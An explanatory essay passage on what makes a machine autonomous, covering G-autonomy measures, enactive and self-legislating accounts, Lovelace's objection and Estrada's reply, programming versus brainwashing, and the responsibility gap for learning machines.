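Suppose X is how far a greenhouse vent is open, and Z is the temperature, sunshine and wind outside. If predictions of the vent's position from the weather alone have an error variance of 4, and adding the vent's earlier positions reduces this to 1, the vent's G-autonomy is ln(4/1), or about 1.39.

Both sets of predictions have to use the weather. Weather changes slowly, so a vent that only followed it would be in a similar position from one hour to the next. The vent's past would then predict its position quite well, even though the weather alone determined that position. Because both sets use the weather, the formula counts only what the vent's past adds to the prediction.

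A simple process gives these figures. At each step, X keeps about 87 percent of its previous value and adds new random noise with a variance of 1, and nothing external affects it. Squaring 0.87 gives about 0.75, so the variance v of X must satisfy v = 0.75v + 1, which makes v equal to 4. The external variables don't help predict X, so predictions based on them alone have an error variance of 4. If the previous value is also known, only the new noise is left to predict, and the error variance falls to 1.

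Pure noise and a system driven completely by its surroundings both score zero. The past values of pure noise contain no information about the next one, so adding them to the prediction doesn't reduce the error. The driven system's past values add no information beyond what the external variables already provide, and only a little unexplained noise remains.

| What determines X | Error variance without X's own past | Error variance with it | G-autonomy |
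|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly its own previous value | 4 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Nothing (pure noise) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| External variables, plus a little noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With real data, the two zeros would be slightly positive, because a model with more inputs always fits a little better by chance.

On this measure, autonomy means being predictable from one's own history. Noise has very high surprisal but no autonomy by this definition. The treasurer scores high because people who know her record can predict her better than people who know only what the builder offered her. Some evidence suggests that the measure tracks something useful, as *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) reports that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy in a predator-prey simulation.

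However, a high score doesn't require an agent. The water in the grower's tanks stays at nearly the same temperature from one hour to the next, whatever the weather, so its temperature has considerable G-autonomy. *Assessment of cerebrovascular interactions and control in coronary artery disease patients* uses the same ratio to study how strongly a signal from a patient's circulation depends on its own past, even though the signal isn't pursuing anything.

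The score also depends on which variables people include. If the grower forgot to record sunshine, she could still infer from the vent's earlier positions whether the day was sunny. Those positions would then improve her predictions, making the vent look more self-determined than it was. Duplicating a variable can instead make the score too low. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) gives the example of an autonomous element that is copied exactly. Neither copy seems autonomous, because the other contains the same information, and the autonomy shows up again only when the two are measured together.

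G-autonomy has two further limits that matter more for machines that innovate. The standard method assumes that the average and variance of X stay the same over time, which is often false of a machine that is learning. The external variables also leave out the designers, whose program is usually constant during the measurement and so can't improve either set of predictions. A metronome that ticks exactly as its maker intended has high G-autonomy. The measure therefore concerns independence from the present surroundings rather than the independence from the designers that defines minimal autonomy.

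Other measures depend more on the machine's internal workings. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared a range of autonomy measures on small simulated agents that had evolved to find their way through a space. Separate runs of evolution produced agents that succeeded with quite different networks, so she could distinguish measures of an agent's behaviour from measures of the mechanism that produces it. One measure of the first type is how much an observer can learn about an agent's movements from its sensors. Two agents that respond identically to every input must get the same score. A measure of the second type, taken from a theory of consciousness, is zero for any network in which signals travel only forwards from input to output, no matter how well the network performs.

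Autonomy is also harder to measure when a machine acts on its surroundings. When a seeker in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game drags a box across the floor, the box's new position partly reflects what the seeker did. An observer who treats the box as an external variable will attribute to it information that came from the seeker. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* therefore uses one measure that discounts the influence of the surroundings, for cases where they drive the agent, and another without that discount for cases where the agent drives them. In most games, the agent and its surroundings drive each other, so neither measure fits perfectly.

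### Making one's own laws

Several writers think this is too permissive. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complains that roboticists use "autonomous" so loosely that other words would do its job better. He wants them to use it as it is used in biology, ethics and law, where it refers to making one's own laws. A thermostat regulates itself, but by a rule somebody else made. Smithers argues that robots must make their own laws to cope with the world people live in, where they will often meet situations new to them.

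A learning machine is a borderline case. In training, AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions in ways nobody had written, but it could not replace the aim of winning. As in Turing's comparison with the Constitution, the machine changes lesser rules under a procedure that stays fixed. If Smithers means that an autonomous agent must make even its highest laws, it is doubtful that people qualify. Müller points out that any choice of goals must have causes, and that people revise their goals by appealing to higher-order ones. He concludes that setting goals is a further degree of autonomy, not a separate kind. That seems right, so a machine that makes only lesser laws can still have some autonomy.

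Kazakçı (2014), in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, asks for machines that devise their own tasks. Such a machine would imagine a type of object that doesn't exist, as Leonardo imagined a human-powered flying machine, and then look for a way to build it. Kazakçı thinks evolutionary programs construct things without forming new concepts. The grower's program presumably wouldn't meet his requirement either, because she had already settled what a timetable was and what made one good.

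Kazakçı also explains why few engineers have tried to build machines like this. On an expensive project such as the Mars rover Curiosity, reliability matters more than almost anything else, so nobody wants the rover to surprise its builders. AI researchers designed machines to avoid bad surprises, which also ruled out good ones. Selmer Bringsjord, co-author of the Lovelace Test, and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu defend a stronger version of this worry in *Are Autonomous-and-Creative Machines Intrinsically Untrustworthy?* They argue that an artificial agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy from the viewpoint of a rational, fully informed observer, and they prove a formal version of this claim that they admit is naive. Their principle treats autonomy and creativity as distinct properties, so evidence that a machine has one is not automatically evidence that it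 has the other.

### Keeping oneself in existence

The *enactive* tradition, which grew out of the theoretical biology of the 1970s, connects autonomy with life. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, distinguish the *constitutive* autonomy studied in this tradition from the *behavioural* autonomy that most engineers mean.

Behavioural autonomy is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with the surroundings. Some writers apply the term very broadly. Froese and colleagues cite one who counts a remotely controlled Mars explorer as an autonomous agent and says that humans and thermostats both have one overriding concern, "what to do next".

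The definition of constitutive autonomy comes from the biologist Francisco Varela. An autonomous system is a network of processes that depend on one another to keep going, and that together make the system a distinct unit. In a living cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules that carry out the reactions, and also the boundary that holds them together. A robot, by contrast, is assembled by its builders, who decide where it begins and ends. By this standard, no robot in 2007 was autonomous, however it behaved.

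Froese and colleagues argue that the behavioural definitions are so easy to satisfy that they could make the word "autonomy" meaningless, while the constitutive one is precise but excludes nearly every machine. They propose treating the two as separate dimensions of a single continuum. That leaves open whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. Varela thought that a system either produces itself or doesn't, but others hold that a system can contribute more or less to its own persistence.

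Constitutive autonomy has almost nothing to do with surprise. A bacterium has it even if microbiologists can predict everything it does, and AlphaGo lacks it even though move 37 was surprising. The enactive view offers one answer to Wheeler's question about what makes a goal the agent's own. An organism must maintain itself to continue existing, and no designer gave it that goal.

But self-maintenance doesn't help to decide who found a solution. If a patient on life support proves a theorem, the proof is still hers. A greenhouse computer that could repair and power itself might still only follow timetables the grower wrote. So constitutive autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to be the source of a solution.

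### Four systems compared

The examples in the table below show how these criteria differ. The thermostat turns a heater on when the room is colder than 18 degrees and off when it is warmer. The random generator produces numbers from electrical noise. AlphaZero is the program that learned chess by playing against itself. The language-model agent is the type companies were using in 2026, which can plan a long task, search for information, run programs and check the results.

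| Criterion | Thermostat | Random generator | AlphaZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers didn't foresee its outputs | No | Yes | Often | Often |
| Its own history shapes its behaviour | No | No | Yes, through training | Yes, in training and during a task |
| Its mechanisms are self-generated | No | No | Largely | Partly |
| It can reflect on and change its mechanisms | No | No | No | Partly |
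| It has its own life-plan | No | No | No | No |
| G-autonomy | About zero | About zero | Low after training | Probably above zero during a task |
| It makes its own laws | No | No | Lesser ones only | Lesser ones only |
| It keeps itself in existence | No | No | No | No |

These are judgements, and some depend on details. Many thermostats turn the heater on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between the two, the heater stays as it was, so the thermostat has a tiny amount of memory and a G-autonomy a little above zero. Most software calculates each random number from a hidden internal state instead of using electrical noise. Somebody who knew the state and the formula could predict every number.

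AlphaZero has low G-autonomy even though it rates highly on history and self-generation. Its parameters no longer change once training is over, so an ideal predictor who could see the board would gain little from knowing the program's earlier moves. Everything AlphaZero learned is in those parameters, and G-autonomy can't measure the influence of constants.

*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) usefully describes the autonomy of a language-model agent as partial. A person sets the overall objective and the constraints, and the agent decides how to proceed. Two people who ask for research on whether climate policies work might get quite different reports, one about econometrics and one about politics, because the agent happened to find different journals. The paper relies on argument and imagined cases rather than experiments.

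Mukherjee and Chang present the random element in such behaviour as one feature of the agent's autonomy, but on Wheeler's and Seth's accounts, pure chance adds nothing to autonomy. The other features Mukherjee and Chang describe are better evidence. The agent adapts to earlier exchanges with its user and can take up new goals in response to its own outputs, so it sets itself smaller goals within someone else's larger goal. People still chose the problem for the run that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which took place a year and a half after Mukherjee and Chang wrote.

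The agent gets only partial credit for self-generation because much of what it learned came from text people wrote, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games. It does better than AlphaZero on reflection, since it can write out a plan, find fault with it and change it. But it doesn't normally alter its own parameters, and its account of its own methods may be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did addition was. So neither machine is simply more autonomous than the other. The random generator does well only on the table's surprise criterion.

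### What has to be added to surprise

Minimal autonomy should be weak enough that a machine could have it while working towards goals that people chose. If a machine produces a solution that nobody on the design team anticipated, at least two more things have to be true for the machine to count as a source of that solution.

1. **Nobody supplied the solution.** The designers, the users and the people whose work the machine learned from had not already given it that solution, or one of the same kind.
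2. **The machine arrived at it because it works.** Its process favours solutions that succeed, and would find a different one if the problem changed.

The condition about supply excludes a pocket calculator. It may multiply two ten-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but its designers had that kind of answer in mind, along with a method for getting it. The condition about success excludes the random generator and the network that stopped recognising cars.

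The grower's program seems to satisfy both conditions, provided that it could also find the trick with the stone floor and the blinds. But a soap film seems to satisfy them too, and hardly anyone would say that a soap film has any autonomy. Suppose that someone wants the shortest network of paths joining the four corners of a square. She fixes four pins between two sheets of glass and dips them in soapy water, expecting the film to form a cross along the diagonals. Instead it forms two junctions joined by a short bridge, with three arms meeting at each junction. The total length is about 2.73 times the side of the square, compared with 2.83 for the cross. Nobody gave the film this layout, it is the shortest one possible, and the film will form another if she moves the pins.

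Boden's dimensions show what is missing. The film responds directly to the pins, by a mechanism that is the same in every soap film and owes nothing to this one's experience. That suggests a third condition:

3. **The machine learned how to find the solution.** Experience shaped the process that led to it, and nobody had fixed in advance what the machine would learn.

The last clause rules out the kind of teaching that Turing called cheating.

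The grower's timetable program fails this condition. She wrote its search and scoring methods, and neither changed while the program ran, so Lovelace's claim still holds for it. The claim is harder to defend for a machine that learned part of its method.

There is a good case that AlphaGo showed minimal autonomy when it played move 37. It probably didn't copy the move from people, and it judged the move partly by what it had learned from playing against itself. There is also a case for the box-surfing seekers, at least by the standards of their simulated world, because they learned the trick through play.

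The designers' surprise is direct evidence only that they did not supply the solution themselves. Checking whether it came from the training data or from people's instructions requires searching both. Mukherjee and Chang believe that in many cases nobody will be able to separate the person's contribution from the machine's, and in those cases it remains open who supplied the solution. Rerunning the machine and altering the problem help to rule out accidents, and also show whether the machine's process favours solutions that work.

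Researchers could test whether learning mattered by running the same program without its training. If AlphaGo's search chose move 37 just as readily with untrained networks, the move would be due to the search procedure, which people wrote. If it chose the move only with the trained networks, the choice would depend on something the machine had learned.

This notion of autonomy is relative to certain people and a certain solution, so a machine may meet it for one solution but not another. Meeting it doesn't imply that the machine is conscious or responsible for what it does. The notion also allows for shared credit. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture drew on the ideas of several mathematicians, so the machine could be the source of the way the proof combines those ideas but not of the ideas themselves.

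## Whether anything designed can be autonomous

A sceptic could accept that nobody gave AlphaGo move 37, and that the program had learned how to find the move and chose it because it worked, yet still deny that AlphaGo had any autonomy. On this view, everything a machine does comes from the people who made it, whether or not they foresaw it. *Lady Lovelace and the Autonomy of Machines* presents Lovelace as the clearest and strongest defender of this position. The philosopher Daniel Estrada posted the essay on his blog in October 2013, while working on his doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, *Rethinking machines* (2014). He states the sceptic's case in order to refute it.

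### The sceptic's argument

Estrada gives Lovelace's objection three steps:

1. Machines can do only what people order them to do.
2. So everything a machine does derives entirely from human orders.
3. So machines are not autonomous.

Estrada traces the argument to *artefact essentialism*, the theory that the nature of an artefact, a thing people make, depends on human thoughts and purposes. A stone on a beach isn't for anything, but it becomes a paperweight when somebody uses it to hold down letters. Estrada quotes the philosopher Peter McLaughlin's version, "No agent, no purpose, no function". The grower's water tanks seem to fit this theory. They always absorbed some heat, but storing it became one of their functions only when she adopted the noon timetable for that purpose.

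No amount of unforeseen behaviour could answer a sceptic who reasons this way. A perfect forgery of a Vermeer is still a forgery because of who painted it. Similarly, the sceptic's claim is about who made the machine, and unforeseen behaviour shows only that its makers failed to expect it. Better technology wouldn't help either, as Estrada points out, because it would only produce more artefacts. On his reading, Lovelace could accept that engineers might build a machine that understands language, but she would say that it did so only because clever designers had arranged it.

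Lovelace probably didn't hold such a sweeping view. In Note G she wrote about what we "know how to order" the Engine to do, and Estrada's first step omits the condition that we know how. Her claim was about a single machine and depended on people's know-how, so Turing could answer it by describing machines that acquire skills nobody knows how to specify. That answer doesn't refute the broader argument.

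### Two meanings of "order"

The argument uses "order" in two senses. In the broad sense, people order whatever results when a machine runs as they built it. The first step is then true, and Turing accepted it in his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), where he said that a machine that departs from its instructions has made a mistake. But the second step doesn't follow, because the results also depend on things nobody ordered, such as the summer weather that partly determined the parameters of the grower's vent program. In the narrow sense, people order only the particular things they ask for. The second step would then follow, but the first would be false, since nobody told AlphaGo to play on the fifth line.

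In the same lecture, Turing imagined a machine that modified its own instructions until they had changed "out of all recognition" but still did worthwhile calculations. He compared it to a pupil who owes much to his teacher but has gone well beyond the lessons through his own efforts.

The sceptic could retreat to the claim that a machine's behaviour derives *ultimately* from people, because they built whatever did the learning. To reach the third step, she would also have to show that nothing with such an origin can be autonomous. Artefact essentialism doesn't establish this, even if it is right about functions. A lifeguard's job exists only because the managers of a swimming pool want someone to do it, so her purpose comes from them. But when she notices a child in trouble behind a slide, she works out for herself the quickest way to reach him.

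Estrada rejects essentialism itself. In *Rethinking Machines part 1* (2014), he calls any artefact with a function a machine, and uses "tool" only for a machine whose function depends on human mental activity. Essentialism implies that all machines are tools. Estrada argues that makers' intentions and users' purposes can't explain the functions of some machines, which he calls "machine participants". A defender of minimal autonomy doesn't need this claim, because a machine might find its own solution to a problem even if people gave it its function.

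Essentialism is also hard to reconcile with a common assumption about artificial minds. As Estrada notes, philosophers such as John Haugeland have held that if engineers built a machine with a real mind, it would no longer matter that it was an artefact. But then some artefacts could stop being essentially artefacts, and essentialists have no account of how that could happen.

Turing faced a related problem in 1950 when he tried to define "machine" to exclude people born in the usual way. He observed that biologists might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell, and he doubted that anyone would call this constructing a thinking machine. The biologists would have produced that person deliberately, but she would surely be as autonomous as anybody else. So deliberately making something doesn't by itself rule out its autonomy.

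### Designing the conditions for growth

The sceptic could reply that a skin cell grows into a person by itself, while engineers have to put a machine together. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) agree with the sceptic about most machines. They belong to the enactive tradition, which connects autonomy with self-maintenance. They say that if a designer fully specifies what a system is, and the system cannot rebuild itself by its own actions, it can only follow the laws in its design, however adaptive or lifelike it seems.

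They nevertheless see no contradiction in artificial autonomy. A designer could provide suitable materials and conditions and let a system form and maintain itself. The grower similarly chooses the compost, warmth and light for her orchids, but the plants make their own leaves.

Di Paolo and Iizuka, like Varela, require processes that keep one another going, and they specify that each would tend to run down without the others. One example is a cycle of chemical reactions that regenerates its own ingredients as long as it has supplies. They think a robot's patterns of behaviour might meet this requirement without a living body, though they considered the robotics of 2007 still far from this. So even researchers with one of the strictest definitions of autonomy don't think it excludes everything artificial.

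Designing conditions and designing behaviour differ only in degree. A plant breeder who knows exactly which flower a cross will produce has largely designed the flower, although the plant grows it. AlphaZero's developers fixed its aim and how it would learn, but not how it would judge positions. The program doesn't maintain itself, so it falls well short of what Di Paolo and Iizuka require for autonomy, but minimal autonomy requires only that nobody fixed in advance what the machine would learn.

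### Fair play for machines

People don't choose their genes or their first teachers. If depending on others for one's character ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. Similarly, Turing said in his 1947 lecture that a mathematician's training is "not unlike putting instruction tables [programs] into a machine". He also said that no one adds very much to the body of knowledge, and asked why we should expect more of a machine.

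Turing made a plea for "fair play" for machines. He was replying to the argument that any given machine will fail to answer some mathematical questions, while a mathematician could keep looking for new methods until she found an answer. Turing pointed out that she would also make blunders along the way. People would overlook her blunders and give her another chance, but they would probably show the machine no mercy.

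Estrada (2018), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, reads the plea as an objection to double standards. That objection doesn't imply that any machine can think or, for the same reason, that any machine is autonomous. Estrada also accepts that people may sometimes want different standards, for example if they expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Comparing machines with people therefore can't refute the sceptic by itself, but to answer the comparison she has to name a difference between the two that matters for autonomy.

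### Brainwashing and programming

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), the University of Helsinki philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They argue that such robots might still not be morally responsible, because of how they acquired these capacities.

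The argument relies on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of careful reflection, that many other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and replace them with Ann's. Beth now enjoys the long hours and approves of them whenever she thinks about her life. Mele says that only Ann is autonomous, although the two women have the same values.

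Mele explains the difference with the idea of a *pro-attitude*, which is any attitude in favour of something, such as a desire or a value. A pro-attitude is not authentically a person's own if she is compelled to have it and didn't arrange the compulsion herself. She is compelled only if she has no way, within her control, to get rid of the attitude or greatly weaken it.

Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots. Without an objective, such as a reward to maximise, a robot would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Engineers supply the objective, and the robot can't get rid of it. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a robot may learn to behave in ways its designers cannot predict, but they think this makes no difference, because its original objective guided the learning.

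They also answer the comparison with people. Outside influences may determine human character too, but they say the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uncomfortable with killing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing strongly influenced him, but he could reject what it taught him.

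The problem with this answer is that people also have built-in pro-attitudes. For example, nobody can simply decide to stop minding pain. Hakli and Mäkelä can't appeal to the fact that evolution gave people this attitude while engineers program robots, because they say that compulsion need not come from an agent. They could reply that people have many competing inborn wants, so a hunger striker can overrule her appetite for the sake of something else, whereas a single objective governs everything a robot learns. But engineers could also give a robot several competing objectives, so this difference doesn't apply to every possible machine.

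Another difficulty is that the brainwashers destroyed values Beth already had, while a new robot has none to destroy. Mele anticipates this with an example in which a devil creates an agent whose values are unshakeable from the start. He considers those values compelled even though the devil overrode nothing, and he says the same about values that someone engineers into an agent before it has any control over its own mind. A small child nearly fits this last description. The main difference is that she will later be able to examine what her parents taught her and give up much of it.

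### How upbringing differs from programming

To help distinguish them, we can ask whether the influence works through the learner's own experience or reasoning, and whether the learner can later give up the result.

| Influence | Works through experience or reasoning | Learner can give up the result |
|---|---|---|
| The brainwashing of Beth | No | No |
| The upbringing of the soldier's son | Largely | Yes |
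| A person's inborn dislike of pain | No | No |
| The grower's rule for scoring timetables | No | No |
| AlphaZero's aim of winning | No | No |
| AlphaZero's judgement of positions | Through experience | Yes, during training |

The table does not include whether the teacher got the result she wanted. The honest treasurer's parents got exactly what they planned, but they raised someone who can think about honesty and could abandon it.

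One machine can show both kinds of influence. AlphaZero's developers programmed its aim, but its judgement of positions developed more like a pupil's. The resemblance is limited, because a training algorithm adjusted AlphaZero's parameters after games. Unlike the soldier's son, the program never considered whether it had good reasons to change its mind.

Hakli and Mäkelä may well be right that a robot with a fixed objective isn't morally responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they make the point more firmly and also ask whether people and robots together could form a responsible agent. But their argument doesn't count against minimal autonomy. Suppose that a month after the brainwashing, Beth solves an old problem about free will. The dean is to blame for her new appetite for work, but he didn't solve the problem. Similarly, AlphaGo's developers gave it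 the aim of winning, but they didn't find move 37.

### The responsibility gap

If a machine can be the source of what it does without being responsible for it, perhaps nobody is responsible when it causes harm. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines create this problem. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But neither can, even in principle, predict the future behaviour of a machine that learns, so Matthias concludes that it is wrong to hold them morally responsible or legally liable for it. He argues that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot resolve.

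Blaming the machine wouldn't fill the gap. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that robots are hard to hold responsible because they can't suffer, and responsibility requires at least the possibility of punishment and reward.

Matthias is right that nobody can predict exactly what a machine will do if its behaviour depends on events that haven't happened yet. But designers can be responsible for a foreseeable kind of harm even if they can't foresee the particular act that causes it. Suppose the grower sells her vent program to a nursery. Over a dull winter it learns to keep the vents almost shut, and on the first hot day of spring it overheats the seedlings. She could not have predicted the parameters or the date. But she knew that the program corrects itself only in the evening, when it might be too late for the plants. She could have added a rule that opens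 the vents fully above 35 degrees, and she is responsible for leaving it out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Matthias's argument in terms of control. In this version, the less people can directly control a technology, the less anyone can reasonably hold them responsible for it. The 35-degree rule would have given the grower control over the worst outcomes without helping her predict anything else.

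In *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias adds that people cannot effectively supervise some machines, because the machines sense more, work faster and remember perfectly. That would excuse an operator who failed to step in within a thousandth of a second, but not a company that chose to use such a machine where a mistake could kill someone. The company could have decided against that use, even if society cannot give up learning machines altogether.

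Risks can also be predictable across many machines. If a manufacturer sells 10,000 vent controllers and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining a crop in a given year, it should expect about ten ruined crops a year, though it cannot predict whose. It can warn customers, improve the controller or set money aside for compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* suggests that the real issue may be how to distribute such risks, which involves asking who is exposed, who benefits and who decides. People already divide responsibility for cars in a similar way among manufacturers, drivers, mechanics and road authorities.

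Some gaps in responsibility will remain, because a machine might cause a kind of harm that no careful designer could have foreseen, and then perhaps nobody is to blame. Blameless harm also happens without machines, and the encyclopedia points out that we don't assume somebody is responsible for every event. An insurer could still compensate the victim.

Designers can be responsible for the harm a machine does even if they deserve little credit for its solutions. They deserve credit for a particular solution only if they had it, or its kind, in mind, but they deserve blame for harm if they neglected a risk they should have noticed. So a manufacturer can't escape blame just by showing that its machine was the source of its own behaviour.

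### Consciousness and moral status

Minimal autonomy also leaves open whether anything matters to the machine. Its conditions concern where a solution came from, whether the machine's process favours solutions that work, and whether the machine learned part of that process. None of them requires feeling, so a program could meet them all without having any experiences. Conversely, a mouse in pain is conscious even if it never solves a problem.

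Philosophers distinguish *moral agents*, who have responsibilities, from *moral patients*, who have rights because harm to them matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is a patient but not an agent. To be a person in the sense that would make it a responsible agent, a machine would usually need consciousness, intention and free will. AlphaGo could find a new move without any of these. A machine with minimal autonomy might be conscious, but its innovations alone wouldn't show that it was.

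Some arguments for robot rights don't depend on consciousness. In his 2018 paper, Estrada discusses the delivery robots that San Francisco restricted on its pavements in 2017, and argues that giving rights to service robots in public places would be fair because it would encourage the interests of people and machines to align. Other writers suggest that if people treat robots as though they had rights, it may be better not to ask whether they really do. These proposals rest on how people and robots live together, so a robot that had never produced a new solution could qualify for rights.

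Lawmakers could decide whether to give robots legal status without deciding whether any robot is autonomous or conscious. Companies can already own property and face lawsuits without feeling anything. The European Parliament has considered giving robots their own legal status to deal with civil liability, but critics replied that this would be "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome" because it would not serve people's interests.
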